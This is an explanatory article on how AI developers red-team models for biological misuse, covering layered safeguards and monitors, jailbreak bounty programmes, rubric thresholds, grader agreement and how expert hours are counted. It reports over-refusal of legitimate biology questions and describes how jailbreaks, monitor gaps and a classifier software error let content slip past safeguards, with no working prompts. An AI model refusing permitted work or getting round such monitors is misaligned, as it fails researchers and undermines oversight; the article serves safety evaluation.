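# Expert Red-Teaming of AI Models for Biological Risk: How Sets of Unsafe Conversations Are Built and What They Measure

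## Why and how AI models are tested for biological misuse

Red-teaming is a form of safety testing in which people try to make an AI model behave unsafely, so that its developer can find and fix the failures. In expert red-teaming for biological risk, the testers often have a research background in virology or biosecurity, and they try to get help with dangerous organisms that the model should withhold. They flag the conversations in which they succeed. The developer can then keep the flagged conversations as a fixed test and count how many of them a new safeguard would have stopped.

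### The worry, and why the test is a conversation

ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and answer in text. Most have no special purpose in biology, but they learn a good deal about it from the scientific papers and online discussions of lab work in their training text. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company, which makes Claude, treats this as a danger. Unlike a web page, a capable model can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong halfway, and it may also supply some of the unwritten know-how ("tacit knowledge") that beginners lack. An attack with a virus could spread far past its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard lab kits have lowered some of the material obstacles that used to protect everybody by default. Anthropic still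 classes the scenario as low probability and high impact.

Developers consider two kinds of user. A novice might use a model to reproduce a known biological threat, and a trained biologist might get further or faster with a model than alone. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (the safety document published with the models) that both could already help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. It judged the added risk limited because these experts already have most of the expertise needed. Novices are the bigger concern because a model might supply the expertise they lack.

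Nobody can directly test whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a pathogen, because a successful experiment would itself be the harm in question. So developers test what the model writes, which they can observe and control. For the same reason, most studies of uplift (how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other resources) use written tasks rather than lab work. Anthropic calls its own text-based trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the person's persistence.

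A conversation is also hard to judge because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes lab tests in which proteins based on a general-purpose model's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, a result drug developers would want. A developer that blocked every conversation close to a dangerous topic would also block a lot of this work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 declined, on biosecurity grounds, a question about a method of preparing clinical samples, while the older Opus 5 and several models that anyone can download answered it. The example shows that biosecurity precautions can block legitimate questions, but one question on one blog is little evidence of how often they do.

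### One request, from prompt to ban

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes, in enough detail to trace the steps, what should happen when a user asks ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, for working instructions on modifying a virus.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The user should get either a refusal or an answer at the level of a general textbook. An attacker may then try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal training. The most useful kind would be a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful questions, because an attacker would need many answers.

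Training alone does not prevent every unsafe response. On challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the release candidate of ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. The rest of the system therefore had to handle ChatGPT agent's unsafe responses to roughly one prompt in eight.

The next layer is the monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and can block the answer. OpenAI built it in two tiers, presumably to save computing power. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies which category of biological content the response falls into, which determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI concedes at least one gap, which is that disallowed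 material could appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the monitor blocks the answer.

In addition to the monitor, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats check conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI bans the accounts responsible and, in extreme cases, may notify the police. This review can be slow. OpenAI's threat model assumes that a would-be attacker has to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so a ban after the first leak may still come in time. To test the process, OpenAI sent two days of its own red-teamers' traffic to the enforcement team, which reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone active in that period.

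OpenAI also pays invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks after launch, and a separate team patches what they find. The company still relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without the others failing (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These layers have also begun to interact. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse more strictly when responding to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

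### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

These are separate questions, and people often run them together. A developer needs a different version of the system for each.

Testers measure a model's capabilities using a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training and answers even unsafe requests. They test the safeguards using the product, or something close to it, with the refusals and the monitor switched on. In tests reported in the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI gave both kinds of version long written questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions meant for launch refused all the questions on operational planning. Someone who saw only the launch results could wrongly conclude that the models knew nothing about planning, and the helpful-only results alone could suggest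 that the public was about to get the answers.

Refusals can distort a capability score even when nobody intends them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, which is an upper bound on what Astra would have scored had it answered every question.

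A later release gives something like a natural experiment on this point. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI launched on 30 October 2026 for approved life-science organisations, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI changed only where the line of refusal runs and who may use the model. On a biological-risk test on which Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, and it scored 78.3% where Astra had scored 63.3%. The knowledge was there all along. (The adjusted score, for what it is worth, came out at 85%, so the 90% for Astra was probably a little generous. If the test is the same set of 60 questions, the gap is three answers.)

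Another weakness of capability tests, which OpenAI acknowledges in all of these cards, is that they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompting, more time or extra tools might bring out more than the testers saw. The tests have also moved beyond questions and answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to work through a simulated laboratory task on three harmless organisms. Capability tests do not measure whether a monitor would catch a dangerous answer before it reached a user, so sets of flagged conversations are used to test safeguards.

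### Who does the testing

Company staff do some of the testing, increasingly using other AI models as automated attackers. But for biology, developers rely on outside testers. The ChatGPT agent launch involved the usual range of outside groups, which differed as much in the access OpenAI gave them as in who they were.

| Testers | What they had access to | What they were looking for |
|---|---|---|
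| Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Helpful-only model | Capability |
| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Helpful-only model | Capability |
| Signature Science, a national-security contractor | Model before safeguards | Capability: help with designing new threats |
| 16 red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Pre-release product with early safeguards | Jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | ChatGPT agent with its safeguards | Jailbreaks |
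| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AI Security Institute | Prototypes of the system | Weaknesses in the model and its monitors |

The British institute also saw material that no ordinary attacker would have, including the monitors' chains of thought (their written reasoning) and the text of the policy they apply. This access gives its testers an advantage over most real attackers, which is what a developer wants. Some organisations test both capabilities and safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a capability test of an OpenAI model without some of its safeguards and, once the model was in limited release, a separate test of whether it refused high-risk biology prompts and still answered harmless ones.

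### The High threshold

How much of this a developer must do depends on how dangerous it thinks the model is. OpenAI first published its rules for deciding that, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, when its models were well short of the capabilities the framework was meant to identify. Under the framework, a model has High biological capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI may release a High model only if its internal advisory group judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

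In April 2025 OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Two months later its executives told reporters that upcoming models would soon reach High, according to Fortune (2025). In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that although each recent gain looked minor alone, a series of such gains can carry a model over a threshold without any single release standing out.

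The evidence had changed only a little. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining many sources. It was better at tasks that required this, and answered 4 of 10 very hard literature questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

The change in label had larger consequences than the change in capability. Because o3 and o4-mini were rated below High, the framework did not require a formal report on their safeguards. OpenAI still deployed a biological monitor for them and tested it, but published only one short paragraph about the test. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had to argue that the safeguards were good enough, and it published a long summary with separate results for the training, the monitor and the red-teaming. The April figures come from the earlier, less detailed kind of document.

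Anthropic took a similar step in 2025, when it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background. The protections include classifiers that watch inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. As of September 2025, Anthropic applied them only to the Opus 4 family.

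High has since become the usual classification for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified all three models in that family as High in July 2026, including the cheapest. Astra received the same classification in September and GPT-Rosalind-6 in October. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI still describes Astra's High classification as precautionary and says that laboratory studies may change it. The definitions of High and Critical may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

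According to OpenAI's system card of April 2025, red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours on the company's models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then simulated how its new monitor would have handled them and found that it would have let 4 through. On its face, this is a very good result. What, if anything, can an outsider conclude from it about how well the monitor protects against someone who means harm?

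## What makes a conversation unsafe, and who decides

The count of 309 unsafe conversations in OpenAI's April test depended on a policy defining what was unsafe and on someone's judgement in applying it. A stricter policy or a more lenient grader would have produced a different number from the same transcripts, but OpenAI published too little about the test to show how different. It published more about its campaign for ChatGPT agent three months later, including the counts at successive stages of review, and those counts fell substantially.

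### Where OpenAI and others draw the line

OpenAI sorts biological content into categories and uses the same categories to train its models, run its monitor and pick out accounts for human review. It names three as the most important.

| Category | What it covers | What an ordinary user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to real bioweapons work and is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | A refusal |
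| High-risk dual-use | Meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a good purpose | Nothing detailed enough to act on |
| Low-risk dual-use | General explanations that would not directly enable lab work, computer-based research or the purchase of materials | An answer |

Teran's commentary for the nonprofit NTI, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. The comparison is useful, but the categories are less sharply defined than it suggests. An answer counts as high-risk if the help is "meaningfully uplifting", and adding small details can turn a general explanation into a usable one. Biologists may disagree about where that change happens.

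The monitor's label applies to the model's response, so a textbook answer to an appalling question is still safe. OpenAI deliberately includes beneficial work in the high-risk category, which means a vaccine researcher can ask an innocent question and get an unsafe response. Read literally, the published definition of that category omits toxins, because they do not replicate. OpenAI presumably covers toxins elsewhere in the taxonomy, since the same system card reports that it quizzed novices about abrin, a plant toxin.

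*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, draws the line differently. It sorts 542 prompts into three sets: the 249 most dangerous, which models should refuse to answer for all general users; 149 on dual-use research, which they should answer only for verified researchers; and 144 that they should always answer. Its scope includes toxins and prions. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review.

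*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) bases its main classification on official sources, such as the US government's list of select agents, instead of expert judgement. Each prompt gets a risk tier by looking up the organism or protein it involves. This has the advantage that any two people who follow the rules will get the same tier, but the tier depends on the organism and hardly at all on the help requested. One prompt in the top risk tier asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might also be the first step in developing an antidote.

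Even a single developer may define "unsafe" in more than one way. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained its filters on "constitutions", written descriptions of what counts as harmful, and used different ones for different experiments. One covers only chemical weapons, so a filter trained on it should let a dangerous biology answer through, and that would be correct under that constitution.

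Where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn can account for a large share of the errors. On the 398 prompts that general users should not get answers to, the four most cautious models in *BioTIER* wrongly answered only about 4 to 6%, and a single theme accounted for 42–45% of those mistakes. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot, and they may well be right, but some developers may have considered the topic and decided to allow it. Refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is correct, which is why the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer scores its own model on *BioTIER*, adds that the benchmark measures refusal "under a specified policy for general users". The same qualification applies to the 309.

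### From 179 submissions to 16

The 16 biosafety PhDs who looked for jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. All of them had already red-teamed the company's reasoning models for biosafety. They worked with the early safeguards switched on, and all their conversations used tools such as the web browser.

Each red-teamer chose a rubric and tried to score as high on it as possible. Each rubric represented a route to a biological weapon from OpenAI's threat model and listed specific content to look for. OpenAI has not published the rubrics, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a rubric lists ten pieces of information, worth a point each, and the developer counts a conversation as unsafe at seven points or more, a conversation that yields six is not counted as unsafe, even if a biologist would find it alarming. If the developer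 lowers the threshold to six, the same conversation becomes unsafe. Dangerous information that is not on the list adds nothing to the score.

The 16 red-teamers made a submission whenever they believed they had obtained something unsafe, for a total of 110. They also sent in 69 submissions that they considered safe but worth a second look. In 25 of those 69, they complained that the model had been too cautious in a harmless conversation. A subject-matter expert guided the scoring, and 16 of the 179 submissions had rubrics that exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of these 16 submissions or decided, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

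| What counts as unsafe | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Anything a red-teamer sent in for review | 179 |
| The red-teamer believed it was unsafe | 110 |
| The rubric score exceeded OpenAI's threshold | 16 |
| The score exceeded the threshold and manual review did not find the content allowed | 16 or fewer |

At least 94 of the 110 submissions that an experienced biologist considered unsafe (85%) did not exceed the threshold. The exact number is unknown because OpenAI reports that 16 of all 179 submissions exceeded it, but does not say whether red-teamers had considered any of those 16 safe. OpenAI also does not say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it allowed, so the number it finally regarded as failures could in principle be anywhere from zero to 16.

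The drop has several possible explanations. The red-teamers may have flagged too readily, since their instructions were to find failures. The thresholds may be so high that an answer can break the policy without coming near the kind of help that worries OpenAI most. This seems likely to explain a good part of the gap, because the policy forbids any detailed, actionable dual-use help, and a biologist who knew that would flag many answers of only moderate concern. But the rubrics may also have been too narrow, so that some dangerous conversations scored low because their content was not on the list. Only in this last case would the count of 16 leave out real dangers, and readers can't rule it out from OpenAI's summary.

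The April figure of 309 looks more like the 110 than the 16, since OpenAI says the red-teamers did the flagging. If the proportions were the same, which is far from certain given the different model and campaign, at most about 45 of the 309 conversations would have exceeded the thresholds. It would then matter a good deal whether the 4 conversations the monitor missed were among those 45 or among the milder ones.

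The two campaigns also used different units. OpenAI counted conversations in April and submissions in July. A submission could contain several conversations that the red-teamer considered unsafe when "taken together", even if none was unsafe alone. The 110 submissions might therefore contain 110 conversations or several hundred, so comparing 110 with 309 doesn't show that the newer model was safer.

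### Cases near the line

OpenAI's taxonomy rates an accurate, undergraduate-level account of how a dangerous virus spreads as low-risk, because it would not directly enable lab work. Marshall and colleagues agree, and 10 of the 24 themes in their always-answer set are topics close to the line between safe and unsafe, such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that cautious models' mistaken refusals most often fall on such questions, and suggests that a better definition of the line would help.

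Confident but wrong instructions are harder to classify. The seven outside experts who tried a helpful-only ChatGPT agent told OpenAI that it still gave incorrect details, which could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Such a conversation might be safer than a refusal if "unsafe" means that the answer would help an attacker, but it is a failure if "unsafe" means that the model was willing to help. *BioTIER* uses the second definition and scores only whether the response contains the requested content, regardless of accuracy. This is probably the better choice for testing a safeguard, because a monitor that lets a wrong protocol through would presumably let the corrected one through too, but it makes the resulting count a weaker measure of danger. Judging accuracy as well would be difficult, since some instructions can be checked conclusively only by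 carrying them out.

A patient user can also collect harmless answers over many sessions and combine them into something that no single answer contained. The "taken together" rule allowed red-teamers, in principle, to submit such a collection. The monitor classifies particular responses and may not flag any of them. OpenAI considers this risk low and cites a test in which novices with ChatGPT agent gained no significant uplift on quizzes about two biological agents. The test is weak support because each quiz lasted 60 minutes and OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, whereas the attacker in its own threat model probes for weeks or months.

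Whether a conversation is labelled unsafe depends on who is asking. OpenAI planned a trusted-access programme in which vetted customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions and refusals only on weaponization. It offers a later biology model, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the stricter refusals for flagged users cover a broader range of dual-use risks. The same answer about growing a virus could therefore be acceptable for a vetted vaccine laboratory and a violation for an anonymous user. A baseline set of transcripts needs to state who is assumed to be asking, which is usually a member of the public.

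The last case is a partial answer that the monitor later blocks. Red-teamers for ChatGPT agent judged whole trajectories, which include the agent's steps as well as its final answer, so they could have flagged text that appeared briefly and then disappeared. OpenAI thinks such fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm. Marshall and colleagues count a partial answer as an answer. If the final answer is empty, they grade the model's written reasoning when they can recover it.

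Weidener and colleagues use five labels, and the refusal rate they find depends heavily on how they count partial answers. Across all models, 30.2% of responses were refusals in the strict sense. Another 15.8% were partial answers, in which the model helped but left out something substantial and added caveats. Counting these as refusals, along with the few responses that contained nothing usable, raises the refusal rate to 47.3%.

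### Checking the graders

Biology experts hand-labeled every example in the test set for OpenAI's monitor, which deliberately included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use content. OpenAI says the labels were "cross calibrated" but gives no further detail. The term usually means that several graders label some of the same examples, discuss where they differ, and adjust how they apply the policy. This makes the labels more consistent, but readers also need to know how consistent they were before this process.

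The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two graders agree, which can flatter them badly. If nearly all conversations are safe, two graders who label at random but rarely say "unsafe" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

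Here is an invented example in which two experts label the same 100 conversations.

| | Expert B: unsafe | Expert B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: unsafe | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Expert A: safe | 6 | 76 | 82 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

A and B agree on 10 + 76 = 86 conversations, so $p_o = 0.86$. A calls 18% of the conversations unsafe and B calls 16% unsafe, so by chance they would both say "unsafe" in 0.18 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03 of cases and both say "safe" in 0.82 × 0.84 ≈ 0.69. That makes $p_e$ about 0.72 and kappa (0.86 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.50, which is "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

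If each expert had called half of the conversations unsafe, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. So an agreement percentage means little unless the reader knows how common each label was.

The table also shows that the size of a baseline set depends on the rule for resolving disagreements. With the same transcripts and experts, the set has 10 conversations if both experts must call a conversation unsafe, and 24 if one is enough. The 14 disputed conversations are probably the subtle ones, which a monitor is also most likely to misjudge.

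Kappa measures only how consistently graders label, so two experts with the same training may share a mistake and still score 1. Graders who have just been through a calibration session will agree more than two experts who have never met, so researchers who publish a kappa should state whether the graders labelled before or after calibration.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured expert agreement on a related task in *FUSE*, where three experts scored how models handled chemical and biological requests. The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for how well a model resisted an attack and 0.85 for how usable its harmful answers were. A model judge ranked the same harmful material in roughly the same order as the experts but scored it 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. With a threshold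 of 60, an answer the experts scored at 50 would get about 68 from the judge and count as unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge's scores to rank systems, not to measure absolute risk.

In *SciHazard* (2026), a committee of three models matched expert ratings of how hazardous a scientific question was in 91.38% of cases. The weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements only lightly, was 0.96, and all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. A one-level disagreement hardly matters on a graded scale, but it changes whether a question is classed as unsafe if the cutoff falls between those two levels.

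Other high agreement figures come from easier judgements. The three models that grade responses for *BioTIER* agreed in about 96% of cases, but they only had to judge whether the response contained what the user had asked for. The model judges in *RefusalBench* also agreed well on whether and how a model had refused (0.887 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa). Agreement tends to fall as the judgement gets harder. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a general safety benchmark for South Asian languages, the kappa between a model judge and human annotators was 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts.

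Annotators can still follow their own intuitions when they have the full written policy. In an exercise described in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators had the complete text, yet three of them failed to flag one violation because they felt, roughly, that piracy isn't really a crime. A biologist who has worked with a pathogen for ten years may have equally firm intuitions about which facts are harmless.

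None of these figures measures how often two biosecurity experts applying the same policy agree that a red-team conversation is unsafe. OpenAI gives no such figure in the ChatGPT agent card for the 179 submissions or the monitor's test set. For its long written questions on biological threats, it reports that it checked a model grader against one trusted biosecurity expert and revised the rubric after the expert's feedback, but it doesn't report how often the two agreed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the agreement between human graders and whether they compared any automated grader with humans. The standard covers capability benchmarks rather than red-teaming and came out a month after the card, so OpenAI was not disregarding it. It would be just as reasonable to ask developers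 for the same information about flagged conversations.

### Grey areas

OpenAI concedes that its policy may conflict with experts' assessments because experts don't fully agree with one another, particularly about dual-use technologies. It accepts that some high-risk content could leak as a result, but says the policy favors caution, so refusing a harmless question is the more likely mistake. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company prefers caution because it does not think it acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

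This argument is sound as far as protecting the public is concerned. If experts disagree about whether some content is unsafe and the developer forbids all of it, the public loses little safety. Researchers do lose some useful answers, which is a real but separate problem. However, the argument works only if the policy forbids all the disputed content, and OpenAI's own admission about leaks suggests that it may not.

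A cautious policy counts more mild material as unsafe, so a large baseline set may contain many conversations that would worry few experts. The effect of caution also depends on what the grader is labelling. *SciHazard* puts ambiguous questions in the higher hazard level, which makes the material look more dangerous. Weidener and colleagues settle three-way ties between their judges by choosing the most restrictive label, which can record a disputed response as a refusal and make the model look safer. Both rules sound conservative, but they can shift a safety score in opposite directions, and a reader who sees only the totals would not know this.

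More expertise would narrow some of these disagreements, such as whether a given instruction would work. Others are about how much scientific usefulness to give up for safety. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes the acceptable level of dual-use risk as a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms, and finds no consensus among AI providers about which level is acceptable. In *BioTIER*, refusal rates on the same 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models, which is consistent with this lack of consensus but also reflects differences in effort.

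There is no shared standard, so the developer decides. OpenAI consulted outside experts on its threat model, but it wrote the policy, set the thresholds and decided which of the 16 submissions to patch and which to allow. The UK AI Security Institute has read the policy text. OpenAI has not published the text, the rubrics or the submissions, partly because they could help an attacker, so other biologists cannot grade the 179 submissions themselves to see whether they also arrive at 16.

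## What an expert hour is and what it buys

The number of unsafe conversations also depends on how hard people looked for them. Sixteen failures in a weekend would suggest a much weaker system than sixteen in a year of full-time work. Developers usually report effort in expert hours, each of which is an hour of work by a red-teamer with relevant skill. But two campaigns of 1,000 expert hours can differ in who did the work, what access they had, what counted as success and even how the developer counted the hours.

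### Four ways to count the time

Calendar time is how long testers have access to a model. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours of that period in conversation with the models. Calling this "a week of testing" would greatly overstate the manual effort.

Logged time comes from records of when testers sent messages. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it leaves out time spent reading, planning or writing up a finding, and it may include hours when a script sent the messages. Self-reported time can include planning, but people misremember, and some may exaggerate.

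The most informative measure would be productive attack time, which counts only the hours a skilled person spent trying something with a realistic chance of working. None of the campaigns described below reports it, and it would be hard to measure because nobody knows beforehand which approaches have a realistic chance.

### How Anthropic arrived at 4,720 hours

Anthropic published an unusually detailed estimate of effort in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, through HackerOne. It received 800 applications, had Claude 3 Opus grade the applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

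Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic built a rubric for each question from the answers of a helpful-only model. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average score of that model's answers. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered.

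They submitted 113 reports, of which Anthropic analysed 85 after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. No report answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, although nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. One report that at first seemed to succeed completely depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

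To estimate the hours behind this result, Anthropic divided the usage logs into time buckets of equal length and counted every bucket in which a participant sent at least one query. If $d$ is the length of a bucket and $n_i(d)$ is the number of active buckets for participant $i$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = d \sum_i n_i(d).$$

The credited time depends heavily on the bucket length $d$. Suppose someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31. With 15-minute buckets that start on the hour, this person is active in two buckets and gets credit for 30 minutes. With 5-minute buckets, the person is still active in two buckets but gets credit for only 10 minutes.

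Anthropic therefore surveyed participants during the programme about how many hours they had worked. It paid $50 per response and told them the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. It then chose the bucket length that brought the total from the logs closest to the total the 69 respondents had reported, and applied this length to everybody.

A different 69 people would have given a different bucket length, so Anthropic estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole population. The computer draws 69 responses at random from the original 69, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the bucket length and the total hours from this sample, then repeats the process 100,000 times. If the totals vary widely, the estimate depends heavily on who happened to respond.

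Anthropic also checked whether the resulting intervals were wide enough. It repeatedly split the respondents into groups of 45 and 24, estimated the bucket length from the larger group, and used it to predict the hours the smaller group had reported. An interval had to cover roughly the middle 99.9% of the bootstrap results to contain the right answer 90% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap interval would have been far too narrow, probably because people differ so much in how they work.

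The final estimate was a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". Excluding automated queries, identified as those sent too fast for a human, changed the mean by less than 150 hours. The interval doesn't account for a bias that all the respondents share. If they all overstated their hours by a fifth, the estimate would be too high by roughly a fifth, and the error would not show up in the logs. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on self-reports may have led to an overestimate.

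A larger reservation is that the participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. An attacker achieves much less per hour against a safeguard that blocks so much, so the 4,720 hours are weak evidence about any system that a company would release.

### The same method a year later

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper of January 2026, supports this reservation. It reports bounty results for four systems, all lenient enough for real use. The task was now to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and a finding counted as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of them at the half-detail standard.

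| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Time that finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers, as in the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
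| The production version, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The strict version of the 2025 design had withstood thousands of hours of attack. In a version that refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The questions and the participants' experience had also changed, but the much lower refusal rate seems likely to explain a good part of the difference.

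Participants now had to report how long they had spent developing each attack. This is closer to productive attack time than any measure in the earlier paper, but it covers only people who found something. For the production system, Anthropic estimates from its logs that participants spent a total of 1,736 hours, while the participant who made the single high-risk finding reported spending 30. Either figure could be given as the time it took to get that finding, but the total is a better guide to how many hours a developer should expect to spend on a similar campaign, because it includes everyone who failed.

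Anthropic also tried to exclude people who had joined the bounty for some other reason, such as free use of the model, by counting queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%. The paper doesn't say whether this filter also applies to the hours. If it doesn't, the 1,736 hours may include time that users didn't spend attacking the model.

The two papers may also count hours differently. The later estimate uses 5-minute buckets, whereas the earlier one used whatever length best fitted the survey. At 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, the average is about 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds. Few people could keep that up by hand, so scripts presumably sent some of the queries.

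Partly for such reasons, Anthropic compares the four systems by high-risk findings per thousand queries instead of per hour. The production system has the lowest rate, at 0.005, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage system before it. However, these rates depend on very few findings. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as its predecessor, we would expect 198,000 attempts to produce 1.7 high-risk findings, and they would produce one or none nearly half the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not, because people learn from their failures. The red-teaming results alone therefore don't establish that the production system is more robust than the one it replaced.

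### Knowing biology and knowing how to attack a model

None of these totals distinguishes between two skills an "expert" might have. Someone who is good at attacking models can get answers out of them, because they know how safeguards tend to fail and can recognise when a partial failure is worth pursuing. Judging whether those answers are dangerous requires biological expertise, which means knowing which questions matter, whether an answer is correct and what a person would still need to ask.

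Anthropic's bounty selected mainly for the first skill. Its participants included academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and they didn't need to know any biology because an automated grader scored the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that many answers in the best-scoring reports contained the right terms but not the context someone would need to act on them. It concludes that participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards. A biologist reading the answers as they came in would probably have noticed this early.

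Experts who know biology but are not skilled at jailbreaking have the opposite weakness. The three PhDs who tested GPT-5.5 for SecureBio had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, and they noticed things that no rubric would have captured. In one case, the model proposed a series of experiments that closely matched an unpublished follow-up study that the expert knew about. In another, it misread a paper and defended its mistake until the expert pointed it out. But they did not focus on jailbreaking, so SecureBio says it is uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

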